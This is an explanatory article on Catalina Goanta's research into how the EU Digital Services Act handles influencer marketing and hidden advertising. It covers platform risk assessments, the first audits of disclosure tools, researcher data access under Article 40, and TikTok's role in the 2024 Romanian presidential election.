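# Catalina Goanta on risk assessments, audits and researcher data access under the EU Digital Services Act

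## Influencer marketing and the duties of very large platforms

Catalina Goanta is a legal scholar at Utrecht University who studies monetization (how people earn money from what they post online) and how European law handles the advertising that comes with it. She has a PhD in European consumer protection and sits on the Reclame Code Commissie, which decides advertising disputes in the Netherlands, according to Tech Policy Press' *Catalina Goanta*. Since 2022 she has led HUMANads, a five-year project with European Research Council funding. The project studies the effect of monetization and what fairness in private law should mean on platforms, according to her staff page, Utrecht University's *Dr. Catalina Goanta*. She also trains consumer authorities to investigate online violations, according to a conference biography, CPDP's *Catalina Goanta*.

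Much of Goanta's work since 2021 concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU regulation that sets duties for online intermediaries, with the heaviest duties on the largest. She objects that legislators wrote its advertising rules for ads that companies buy from platforms. A good deal of social media advertising is now influencer marketing, in which a content creator promotes something in return for money, goods, services or commission, and the platform may have no part in the deal. If the creator does not tell the audience about the payment, this is hidden advertising, which EU consumer law already prohibits. How far the DSA helps to enforce that prohibition depends on a few definitions.

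### How the DSA supervises the largest platforms

The strictest duties fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs), which the European Commission designates from among services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 34, a VLOP must assess the harms that its own service may cause, known as systemic risks. It must carry out this risk assessment once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

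The recitals (explanatory paragraphs ahead of the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) describe four categories of risk. The first is the spread of illegal content and illegal activity, such as the sale of counterfeit goods. The second is damage to fundamental rights, which include consumer protection as well as free expression, privacy and the rights of the child. The third covers elections, public debate and public security, and the fourth covers public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being. For each risk, Article 34 requires the company to examine its own design choices, including its recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions and their enforcement, systems for selecting and presenting ads, and data practices.

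Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit by an outside firm, which the platform chooses and pays. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on whether the platform meets its DSA duties. If the opinion is "positive with comments" or "negative", the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform must publish the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit and its response, though it may remove confidential material. Article 40 allows regulators, and researchers approved by a national authority, to request internal data. The Commission can investigate a VLOP and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

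The platform makes the first judgement about which harms matter. If the law's definitions don't clearly cover hidden advertising, the platform can easily leave it out of its risk assessment.

### "Human ads" and the amendments of 2021

Goanta raised the problem in *Human Ads Beyond Targeted Advertising* (2021), an essay published on the academic law site Verfassungsblog while the DSA was still a proposal. She distinguishes two advertising markets. In the first, a brand pays a platform such as Facebook for space and an audience, and the platform labels the ad "Sponsored" and lists it in a public library. In the second, the brand hires a person to advertise. These "human ads" work because followers like and trust the creator, and because the ads look like the creator's other posts. Brands and creators mostly agree terms between themselves, sometimes with help from a new industry of agencies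 and data firms. The Commission's draft covered ads that platforms are paid to display but did not cover human ads, which is why she calls monetization the DSA's "blind spot".

Consumer law already binds influencers and brands, but Goanta gives practical reasons for involving platforms too. Media law, consumer law and self-regulation all cover influencers, and the authorities that apply them have overlapping powers and different sanctions. There are also far too many creators to handle one at a time, whereas a platform can add a label or a check for every account at once. Even the first legal step, deciding whether someone is a trader, requires individual assessment. In *Kamenova*, the EU Court of Justice declined to treat a person as a trader merely because they had a handful of listings on an online marketplace.

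From this, Goanta draws a broader proposal to move from "content as speech" to "content as compliance". Lawyers usually ask whether a post's author had the right to publish it. She wants them also to ask whether the post meets the duties that attach to a commercial act, and she wants authorities to check this at scale, using the kinds of data that platforms themselves have. The slogan slightly overstates her argument, because compliance cannot simply replace speech when a campaign pays an influencer for a political message. She points out that treating such a post as a transaction leads to more transparency than treating it as political speech, but she does not resolve which should apply.

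Her essay backs three amendments in the European Parliament's *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2021), which the Danish member Christel Schaldemose wrote for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection:

- A new recital 39d asked providers to make sure that users can recognise paid posts by "digital influencers" as advertising, and can see any part of the contract that bears on the content.
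- The definition of "advertisement" would cover information that promotes a message "directly and indirectly". The committee's stated reason was to include influencers who do hidden marketing.
- A new Article 13c required prominent marking of ads, to a common specification from the Commission, and the name of whoever finances each ad. Researchers, NGOs and authorities could ask for information about the payments.

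The amended definition would probably not have covered influencer marketing. It widened the kind of promotion that counts, but still required the platform to display the message "against remuneration". A lawyer might have argued otherwise, because the draft elsewhere defined remuneration to include indirect payment. Of the three texts, only the recital named influencers, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties. Goanta thought the package was an improvement, but that it would still produce conflicting readings until someone defined what influencers are in law.

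The committee adopted its report in December 2021, after her essay, by 36 votes to seven, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal*. Parliament then negotiated the final text with the Council and the Commission. *The regulation of digital advertising under the DSA* (Duivenvoorde and Goanta, 2023) reports that the committee's attempt to bring influencers under the definition of advertising failed. Recital 68 took over much of the wording of recital 39d but has no sentence on influencers. The final text kept parts of Article 13c. Platforms must mark ads prominently and say who paid for them, but only for ads in the narrow sense, and voluntary standards replaced the Commission's binding specification.

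### What the final text reaches

After the amendments were dropped, Goanta stopped asking for a wider definition of advertising. In a second essay, *Now What* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), she looks for other ways to bring influencer marketing under the DSA, chiefly through the concept of illegal content, and proposes a technical interface through which authorities could check compliance. She and Bram Duivenvoorde, a colleague at Utrecht, develop the analysis in detail in a 2023 article.

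Article 3(r) of the DSA defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message and that an online platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". If a brand pays a creator by bank transfer, the platform receives nothing for the promotion, so the post is not an advertisement under the DSA. This part of Goanta's reading is firm, and it affects how other rules apply. Article 28(2), for instance, forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, but a recommender system may still profile a fourteen-year-old and show her a post that a brand paid a creator to make.

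Platforms have also begun to broker such deals themselves. Duivenvoorde and Goanta describe TikTok's Branded Missions, introduced in May 2022. A brand pays TikTok, which shows the brand's request to creators. Creators then make videos, and the brand picks those it wants to reward. The money may reach the creator through TikTok, or TikTok may reward the creator with extra views. Duivenvoorde and Goanta call the results "hybrid ads" and argue that they fall under Article 3(r) because the platform now takes payment. They write in the abstract that such ads "may" fall under the advertising rules, and in the conclusion that they "do". "May" is safer, because the definition plainly fits when TikTok turns a winning video into an ad for a paying brand, but it is hard to say that anyone paid TikTok specifically to promote a video that a creator made for the mission and the brand never chose. They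 also suggest that any native advertising that a recommender system spreads is a new form of targeted advertising. This is persuasive as a description of how feeds work, but Article 3(r) does not support it, because the definition depends on payment.

Goanta's claim that hidden advertising is illegal content under the DSA is well supported. Article 3(h) defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaks EU law or a member state's law. Recital 12 gives sales "in infringement of consumer protection law" as one example. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading marketing, bans paid editorial content that does not reveal the payment, and bans traders from posing as consumers. In *Peek & Cloppenburg*, the Court of Justice interpreted "payment" to include benefits other than money. The judgment was not about influencers,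 but Commission guidance applies the directive to them, and a French law of June 2023 expressly treats undisclosed influencer advertising as illegal content under the DSA.

Authorities can order a platform to act against an illegal post under Article 9, and anyone can report one under Article 16. When Goanta and Pietro Ortolani looked at Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and Twitch before the DSA, users could mostly report crimes and breaches of intellectual property, and had no way to complain about breaches of consumer law. Goanta argues in a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay that Article 16 should change that. But Article 8 rules out any general duty for platforms to monitor posts, and Duivenvoorde and Goanta consider reporting posts one by one practically impossible at the scale of the influencer industry.

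Undisclosed ads are also hard to prove, because the facts that make them illegal usually lie outside the post, such as a contract or a gift of free clothes. A notice gives a platform legal knowledge of illegality only if a diligent provider can recognise it without detailed legal examination, and a photograph of a jacket rarely makes the illegality that clear.

Article 26(2) requires every online platform, except those run by small firms, to give users a way to declare that a post contains "commercial communications", and to show other users a clear label, such as "paid partnership", on declared posts. Goanta's account of this disclosure function is open to challenge. The 2022 essay treats Article 26 as part of a framework that leaves out influencer marketing, and the 2023 article mentions the function only when discussing hybrid ads. But Article 26(2) uses the term "commercial communication"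 rather than "advertisement". The term comes from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, where it covers promoting a business "directly or indirectly", whether or not a platform is paid. That wording is close to the phrase the committee failed to get into Article 3(r). The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of a Commission review of consumer law, also lists the function among the rules that improve transparency in influencer marketing. Under Article 39, a VLOP must also include posts declared this way in its public advertising archive.

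The DSA thus covers the ordinary influencer deal more directly than the phrase "blind spot" suggests, but only if the influencer declares it. Article 26(2) requires the platform to provide a tool for declaring commercial content and to label what is declared. It does not require the creator to use the tool, or the platform to check. The creator's duty to disclose comes from consumer law.

**Trader information.** Platforms on which consumers can conclude contracts with traders must collect and verify the traders' identities (Article 30) and design their interfaces so that traders can give buyers the information the law requires (Article 31). Goanta thought these duties would probably not apply to Instagram, because in 2022 its European version had a shopping section but no checkout, and Recital 1 mentions social networks and marketplaces separately. That was a fair reading of a service where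 the purchase happens elsewhere, but a service can be both a social network and a marketplace, and the answer changes once users can buy inside the app. Recital 72 also supports her case more than she acknowledges. It extends traceability to traders who promote products "on behalf of brands, based on underlying agreements", a description that fits influencer contracts. According to a Parliament research briefing, as reported by the trade publication Net Influencer, platforms must collect identity information from influencers who act as traders. Under the wording of Article 30, this is true only if the platform is also a marketplace.

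In 2023 Duivenvoorde and Goanta added an argument missing from the earlier essays, that hidden advertising is so common that it "may" be a systemic risk under Article 34. It would then fall within the yearly cycle of risk assessment and audit. Two recitals offer some support. Recital 80 refers to illegal content that spreads through "accounts with a particularly wide reach", and under Recital 84 platforms should attend to misleading content. A company could reply that the severity and reversibility of a harm also matter under Recital 79, and that the harm from an unlabelled post about a lip balm is minor and easy to reverse. The text of the DSA does not settle the matter, and Duivenvoorde and Goanta leave it open for hybrid ads.

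### The same promotion by two routes

Suppose a cosmetics brand wants a creator with half a million followers to praise a face cream. It can contact and pay her directly, or it can pay the platform to run a campaign that she takes part in and to promote her video. Viewers may see the same thirty-second video either way.

| DSA provision | Deal by email | Deal through the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform must label the ad, name the advertiser and explain the targeting (Article 26(1)) | No | Yes |
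| Limits on profiling with sensitive data and of minors (Articles 26(3) and 28(2)) | No | Yes |
| Platform must offer a disclosure function (Article 26(2)) | Yes | Yes |
| Entry in a VLOP's public ad archive (Article 39) | Only if the creator declares the post | Yes |
| Notices and orders against illegal content (Articles 9 and 16) | If she hides the payment | If the commercial purpose stays hidden |
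| Trader identity and information (Articles 30 and 31) | Only if the service is also a marketplace | Only if the service is also a marketplace |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Arguable | Arguable |

In the deal by email, if the creator uses the disclosure function, viewers see a label and the post enters the archive. Otherwise the platform has no record that anyone paid her, and someone else has to find out and complain. Few creators seem to disclose, judging by the figures that Duivenvoorde and Goanta cite. In a study of 400 influencers in four countries over twelve years of Instagram, about 2.5% of posts carried a disclosure. That number is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many of the other posts were ads. Affiliate links earn the creator a commission, so posts containing them should always carry a disclosure, but earlier research on YouTube and Pinterest found one on about 10%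 of such posts.

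## What risk assessments and audits show about hidden advertising

Duivenvoorde and Goanta wrote in 2023 only that hidden advertising "may" be a systemic risk, which platforms would then have to assess. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues go further in *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), counting it among the illegal content whose spread can be a systemic risk and treating it as one of two main factors in the suspected interference with Romania's 2024 presidential election. They also admit that the concept is hard to define, so a platform could easily disagree.

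### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk

Article 34 does not define "systemic risk", and Goanta and colleagues use hate speech to show that one kind of post can fit all four of its risk categories. Some hate speech is illegal, so a recommender system that amplifies it spreads illegal content. The same posts can harm their targets' fundamental rights to dignity, private life and equal treatment. They can distort public debate or an election, and they can contribute to gender-based violence and damage people's mental well-being. The paper focuses mainly on researchers, who must name a systemic risk when they ask for data.

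Hidden advertising is just as hard to assign to a single risk category. An unlabelled post is illegal content and affects consumer protection, and depending on the product and the audience, it may also affect an election or children's health. A company can write about each of these risks in general terms without discussing undisclosed brand deals.

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, argues that this vagueness favours the large companies that the DSA is meant to restrain. She compares Article 34 to a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an encyclopaedia sorts animals into categories such as "stray dogs" and "belonging to the emperor". People disagree about what good "civic discourse" is, for example, so somebody has to decide what harms it, and the DSA lets the platform decide first. Calling the matter a "risk" makes a political choice look like a technical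 one, best left to in-house experts and consultants. Griffin concedes that governments can abuse stricter rules for online media.

Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, starts from that danger. A regulator can measure a factory's carbon emissions and set a limit, but it has no such measure for harm to public debate. A government that wrote detailed standards for content moderation would also gain power over the debate that decides who governs. Eder therefore wants the Commission to run a procedure and leave the standards open. Platforms publish their assessments, auditors and regulators review them, civil society groups criticise them, and platforms have to respond in the next round. Over the years, this "virtuous loop" should make the standards more specific. Eder wrote before any platform had published a report, so the proposal was untested.

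Neither argument fits hidden advertising very well. EU law already bans it, so the Commission could tell platforms to estimate how much of it they carry without taking sides in a political debate, at least where the advertising is commercial rather than political. Eder's reason for restraint is therefore weak here. Griffin's point about contested values also loses some force, since legislators have already made the value choice. Her point about who decides still holds, because the company judges whether the harm is large enough to include in its risk assessment.

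### How an audit works

The independent audit is supposed to check that judgement. Article 37 entitles the auditor to see the platform's data, visit its premises and question its staff, and the Commission's delegated regulation on audits sets out how to do the work. In practice, the platform also supplies much of the standard it is audited against. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit by the accountancy firm BDO, lists among X's responsibilities working out which duties apply, interpreting them and developing benchmarks for meeting them. X's management also gave BDO a signed statement about X's compliance.

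The delegated act gives auditors a wide choice of methods. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of a "test", which can consist of "measurements, experiments or other checks" and may cover algorithms. For instance, an auditor could open an account, publish a commercial post and check what viewers see. Auditors may also use samples, but they must choose the sample's size and method to reduce the chance of missing a breach, and the platform must not interfere. They also set a materiality threshold, the point beyond which the platform's errors would change their conclusions.

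*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same act, adds that auditors must justify their sample size and technique. It recommends that they draw samples of content suited to each risk and check them against the law. A sample taken before moderation shows what people upload, and one taken afterwards shows what users see. Such a check would help find hidden advertising but would miss some of it, because a reviewer can spot an unlabelled discount code or affiliate link but not a bank transfer from a brand.

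The auditor gives a separate verdict on each duty. A single "negative" makes the overall opinion negative. If there is none, a single "positive with comments" makes the overall opinion "positive with comments". An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why. The platform publishes its response to any recommendations in an audit implementation report.

### Eight audits of the disclosure function

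The part of the audits closest to influencer marketing covers Article 26(2), on the disclosure function. In *DSA Audits*, Taylor Annabell compared how auditors assessed compliance with it on eight platforms in the first round of audits, published in late 2024, and all eight passed. Annabell often writes with Goanta, but this comparison is her own work.

| Platform | Auditor | Verdict on Article 26(2) | Recommendation | Platform's answer |
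|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Positive with comments | List every place where commercial posts appear, and update labels when a post becomes a paid ad | Promised the list by the end of 2024 |
| Instagram | EY | Positive | None | – |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Positive | None | – |
| Pinterest | EY | Positive | None | – |
| Snapchat | EY | Positive | None | – |
| TikTok | KPMG | Positive with comments | Assess and strengthen the IT controls behind the function | Agreed |
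| X | FTI Consulting | Positive with comments | Finish a reporting space for undisclosed deals and consider a label | Refused |
| YouTube | EY | Positive with comments | Let users declare ordinary videos in the YouTube Studio phone app | Agreed, while maintaining that it already complied |

The only procedure common to all eight audits was asking managers, or the staff in charge of the relevant controls, how the platform handled disclosure. Seven platforms had a tool for declaring a post as commercial, and the auditor found it in the service each time. Five audit reports describe checking that the label was visible, and five describe inspecting the code behind the tool. Four mention the platform's policy on commercial content, and two mention checking that the label existed in the languages of EU member states.

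The audits differed even when the same firm did them. EY wrote five of the eight reports but checked translations only for Facebook and Instagram. On YouTube, it noticed that people could declare an ordinary video as commercial content when uploading from a computer but not from a phone. On Pinterest, it did not mention the "paid partnership" tool that the company offers to influencers. It wrote that commercial content automatically carries phrases such as "Promoted by", which does not match Pinterest's own policy. Annabell could not tell whether EY had overlooked the influencer tool or thought it out of scope. Either way, Pinterest's positive verdict is poor evidence about influencers' posts.

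Evidence of sampling was even more limited. EY reported using samples for Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but didn't give their sizes. Only Deloitte gave a size, for LinkedIn, where the sample was a single video showing how to reach the tool. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that a sample of commercial posts carried the "Paid Partnership" label but didn't explain how it had picked them. If it picked from posts that users had already declared, the check could show that the label works but not how many ads lack one. Annabell worked from the published versions of the audits, and the auditors may have done more than they reported.

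X's pass is the strangest of the eight. X had no button for declaring an ad and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad. FTI instead commented that X could not detect unlabelled ads and relied on users to report them. X was already building a dedicated reporting space, which would pause an undisclosed ad until its author marked it. FTI recommended that X continue with this and consider adding a button that would put a "Commercial Content" tag on a post. X rejected both measures in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), saying that FTI had given it a positive finding and that users could already report violations of its paid partnership policy.

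Annabell correctly objects that FTI misread the law, because Article 26(2) does not require platforms to look for undeclared ads. The harder question for X was whether a hashtag that users type themselves counts as a "functionality" provided by the platform. FTI concluded that it does and suggested that X consider adding a button. X then cited this favourable conclusion as its reason for not adding one.

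Article 26(2) sets no threshold for compliance, and no auditor proposed one. The article also does not specify how easy the tool must be to find, or whether it must work on both phones and computers. Platforms filled some of these gaps themselves. Snapchat's audit uses the company's definition of "unambiguous" as "leaving no room for multiple interpretations", which hardly helps in judging an actual label. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reviewed Meta's own definitions of when a user must disclose. Annabell wants auditors to test such definitions against consumer law, which would at least give every platform the same standard.

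### Using the tools as an influencer would

Annabell had already examined some of these tools with Laura Aade, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, and Goanta in *(Un)disclosed brand partnerships* (2024). They selected 28 policies on commercial content from 172 platform documents. They then did a "walkthrough" of Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, going through each interface as a user would and recording the screens and steps. On Instagram and TikTok they tried two types of account.

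All four platforms had disclosure tools, but some were easy to miss. Snapchat put its label behind a three-dot menu and gave creators no hint of it. TikTok listed disclosure under "more options", low enough on the screen that a creator could press "post" without seeing it. On Instagram, the steps for disclosing depended on the type of account and on whether the creator was making a story, a reel or a post. YouTube Studio required uploaders to state whether a video was made for children but left the declaration of paid promotion optional. Annabell and colleagues conclude that these designs put a creator's reach ahead of consumer protection.

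Instagram was the only platform that ever prompted them to say whether a post was commercial. The pop-up appeared when they tagged a brand and wrote "sponsored by", but not when they wrote "sponsoring". The detection was crude, but it shows that a platform can prompt users before a post goes out.

The platforms' policies had problems too. All four platforms used the word "paid" in their labels, although free products and trips also count as payment, and YouTube's policy did not mention gifts. Instagram told influencers that posts promoting their own brand were not branded content, but an influencer who poses as an ordinary customer of their own brand breaks the law. Only YouTube explained how it handled violations. Instagram's documents did not mention any consequences for failing to disclose advertising, and TikTok warned that it "may" remove the post.

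Auditors passed all four services on Article 26(2) and made no comment on Instagram or Snapchat. Annabell finds this troubling, and it suggests that the auditors asked too little. But the two sets of findings are compatible, because a company can meet Article 26(2) and still bury the disclosure function in a menu. The walkthrough relied on three researchers' reading of the screens, and they did not watch influencers at work or measure whether a more prominent button leads to more disclosure. A platform could find that out by moving the button for some users and comparing the results. The delegated act defines a test broadly enough for an auditor to ask for those figures.

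### The auditors' side

In the first round, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. They had no settled benchmarks for duties as open-ended as those on systemic risk, and BDO warns in its report on X that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results. Albert (2025) reviewed the 19 audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that, under these conditions, most firms checked paperwork. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a countermeasure, and they mostly recommended clearer policies and records.

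Several audit firms also declined to judge any duty that the Commission was already investigating. Their industry coalition, the European Contact Group, recommends this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Because of these investigations, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on how Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, three of the main platforms for influencer marketing, handled systemic risk. People outside the companies and the regulators therefore could not learn from those audits whether the risk assessments were any good, including on hidden advertising.

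FTI, by contrast, judged X's risk management during a Commission investigation. It gave negative verdicts, partly because X had not properly examined how its advertising practices and recommender systems affected the risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. Albert warns that platforms may replace critical auditors with deferential ones. The sequence of events supports his concern but does not prove X's motive, and he acknowledges that some other EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically.

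BDO's audit covered 75 requirements. It reached a positive or positive-with-comments verdict on 51, including Article 26(2), so X passed on disclosure for a second time. For 14 others, no relevant event had occurred, and BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It gave no opinion on the remaining ten because of the Commission's proceedings. These include the main duties on risk assessment and mitigation, and the public advertising archive, where declared influencer posts are supposed to appear. BDO said it did not have the documents setting out the Commission's reasons or criteria. That is a real difficulty for a firm that must give reasonable assurance, but FTI had faced much the same one.

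The audit firms have a commercial interest in the results, since the platforms are their clients. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms. KPMG (2026) reports "steady improvement" in the second round. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, those with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Either better compliance or more lenient auditing could explain these changes.

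### Monetization in the later reports

Platforms' own coverage of monetization is still poor. In March 2026 the campaign group What to Fix rated the third year of risk assessments from seven social media services. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) uses five criteria:

- whether the platform describes its monetization features;
- whether it considers that payments may encourage harmful content;
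- whether it considers that payments may fund harmful people or groups;
- whether it considers the effects of cutting off someone's income;
- whether it discusses countermeasures and how well they work.

The monetization scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 out of 20 for X. X could score highest while refusing to add a disclosure label because What to Fix rated how companies handle the money that passes through their own services. A brand deal agreed by email is largely outside its criteria, so even a high score would not mean that a platform had examined hidden advertising. The group also campaigns on this subject, and its scores depend on its own judgement of what an adequate assessment contains.

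The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national Digital Services Coordinators, to report each year with the Commission on the most prominent systemic risks. In its second report, the Board (2026) names monetization policies as a factor in at least seven kinds of risk, including scams, health misinformation and harm to civic discourse. It credits these points mostly to civil society groups, and What to Fix was among those that submitted evidence. So one part of Eder's loop seems to work, since outside criticism is reaching regulators. But judging by the low scores, it has not yet reached the platforms' assessments.

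Hidden advertising gets only scattered mentions. Unlabelled branded content is mentioned as a way to sell restricted goods covertly. The pages on consumer protection mainly cover fake reviews and scams, and they mention influencers because influencers can earn commission by promoting a scam. Civil society groups also warned the Board that children may mistake a creator's commercial message for personal advice.

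The European Board for Digital Services notes that some companies and civil society groups pointed to sanctions for creators who fail to disclose commercial partnerships as a countermeasure. Some marketplaces reported reviewing influencers' posts by hand. The Board does not assess whether any of these measures work. It declines, as it did in its first report, to call any measure a "best" or even "good" practice, and it states that nothing in the report is guidance on compliance. Platforms cannot learn from the report how thoroughly they should examine undisclosed brand deals.

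In May 2026, the Commission made the first finding of a breach of the risk assessment rules, against the online marketplace Temu. It concluded that Temu had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal products on its service and the resulting harm to consumers. The case was about goods, not advertising, but the decision makes it harder for a company to argue that harm to consumers is too minor to include in a risk assessment.

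## How researchers can request platform data

Platforms and their auditors have published little about undisclosed brand deals, so outside researchers would have to measure them. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get the data. Under Article 40(12), a researcher can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. Platforms often supply this through a research API, an interface from which approved researchers can download data. Article 40(4) covers internal data, such as which videos the recommender system showed to which users. To get it, a researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. If the coordinator approves, the applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" for that one project, and the coordinator requests the data from the platform.

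Both routes require researchers to study systemic risks, disclose their funding, protect the data and be independent of commercial interests. For internal data, they must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. Some civil society groups that do scientific research can qualify.

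Researchers have struggled to access even public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list Commission proceedings on this point against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were in breach. The case against X, which also concerned other duties, ended in a fine.

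### From application to access

The procedure for internal data comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

1. The research team applies through the Commission's online portal, with a separate application for each platform. It describes the project and its funding, the data it wants, why it needs them and how it will protect them.
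2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For many of the largest platforms, including TikTok, this is Ireland. A team can also apply to the coordinator in its own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the file. Within 80 working days, the deciding coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" or tells the team why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay. The request sets the dates of access and the method, for instance a download or a secure environment that the data cannot leave.
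3. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator decides within 15 days.
4. If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. Otherwise the mediation must start within 20 working days of the platform's request and last no more than 40. If it fails, the coordinator's decision stands, although the platform can go to court at any point.
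5. The platform gives access, together with codebooks and whatever other documentation the team needs to understand the data.

The process takes about eight months if everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody extends it. The team may then use the data only for the approved project and may not show them to peer reviewers, as Coimisiún na Meán points out. That makes the results harder to check. Another team would have to make its own request, but the coordinator publishes an overview of every reasoned request, so the new team would know what to ask for.

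### The standoff

An application must describe the format and scope of the data and, "where possible, the specific attributes". This requirement creates what Goanta and eight co-authors call a "standoff", because researchers have to name the data they want but only the platform knows what it collects, infers and stores. The platform can demand more detail if a request is vague, and if researchers guess wrong, it can answer that no such data exist or that the data are already public.

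Goanta and colleagues think that data inventories, in which platforms list the data they hold, could help. The delegated act now requires a similar "data catalogue" that describes the available data and their structure. But each platform writes its own catalogue, which need not be complete. The European Commission wants the catalogues to include especially data on the risks that platforms have identified in their risk assessments. Those assessments rarely discuss hidden advertising, and a platform that has left it out of its assessment can easily leave it out of its catalogue too.

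Researchers may still request data that the catalogue omits, but they need some evidence that the data exist. Goanta and colleagues suggest looking for it in the platform's own public documents, and they try this on TikTok's role in the 2024 Romanian presidential election. A coordinator can also question a platform's claim that it doesn't have the data, or consult an outside expert.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

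Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round on 24 November 2024. His support had risen from 5% to 23% in three weeks, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. Declassified intelligence documents linked more than 25,000 TikTok accounts to the campaign behind him. In December, TikTok removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. TikTok, quoted by VSquare, said the network worked more through comments than videos. The comments made the videos look popular, and the attention also led TikTok's search function to suggest Georgescu to more users.

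Money passed through the app as well. TikTok viewers can buy virtual gifts for livestreamers, who can turn them into cash. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports suspected payments of at least €1 million through such gifts.

An influencer campaign paid for by the centre-right party PNL also ended up helping Georgescu, according to an investigation by the Romanian outlet Snoop.ro that Kroet (2024) summarises in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*. About 130 influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming one. The campaign's hashtag reached 2.4 million views, often on posts without a label, according to EDMO's *Analysis of the 2024 Romanian presidential elections*. The payments were hard to see even for people who studied the campaign closely. EDMO's analysis calls the influencers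 unpaid, whereas the civil rights group Liberties describes them as "unknowingly" paid.

On 20 November, before the vote, Goanta wrote on Bluesky that she had scraped and analysed 40 TikTok videos from an influencer campaign for the same election, and linked to an article on the HUMANads site, *Influencers & elections*. The day after the vote, she wrote that there seemed to be "a candidate behind this campaign", the winner. If this was the campaign that Snoop.ro later investigated, a rival party had paid for it, and nobody could have learned that from the videos.

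Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round in December, citing possible foreign interference. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend that decision. The Commission also opened a formal proceeding against TikTok in December over its handling of risks to the election. The case was still open when Goanta and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2025.

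Outsiders can do quite a lot about fake accounts using only public data. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes how a campaign group found hundreds of suspicious TikTok accounts before the 2025 election rerun, from which Romania excluded Georgescu. The group reported the 205 that were active, and TikTok removed 184 of them. Undisclosed payments are much harder to find with public data.

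### Which data researchers can already get

Goanta and colleagues collected the kinds of data that earlier studies of platform manipulation and hidden advertising had used. A study of hidden advertising might need posts, account details, likes and views over time, links between influencers and sponsors, moderation decisions, and records of what the recommender system promoted.

The team turned these needs into 41 specific items and searched TikTok's privacy policy, branded content policy and help pages for evidence that TikTok processes each one. They then checked whether researchers could get each item from TikTok's Research API or from data donations, in which users request their own data and share it with researchers. To see what a donation contains, they requested the data from their own TikTok research accounts. They left out scraping because it breaks TikTok's terms of service.

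According to their table, the API fully provides 18 of the 41 items and partly provides five. Thirteen items are missing from both the API and data donations. These include every item on moderation, most of those on recommendation, users' gender, the type of account and the demographics of a video's audience. A donation contains a viewing history, but it mixes videos that TikTok recommended with videos the user found in other ways. The API supplies only the "top" 1,000 comments on a video, and TikTok does not explain what "top" means. This matters because the fake accounts in this case worked mainly through comments.

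The API's worst gap for research on hidden advertising is that it omits the paid partnership tag on declared posts. Researchers who download influencers' videos therefore can't tell which ones the creators declared as ads, unless the caption says #ad. Data donations include the tag, but only for the donor's own posts, and influencers who hide their payments have little reason to donate their data.

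The paper names livestream gifts as one way people manipulated the election, yet none of the 41 items concerns gifts or payments. TikTok must have records of gifts, since it sells them and pays the creators. The delegated act's examples of useful data include the prices and quantities of services a platform provides, which could well cover gifts. But researchers cannot use Article 40 to obtain records of bank transfers that TikTok never handled.

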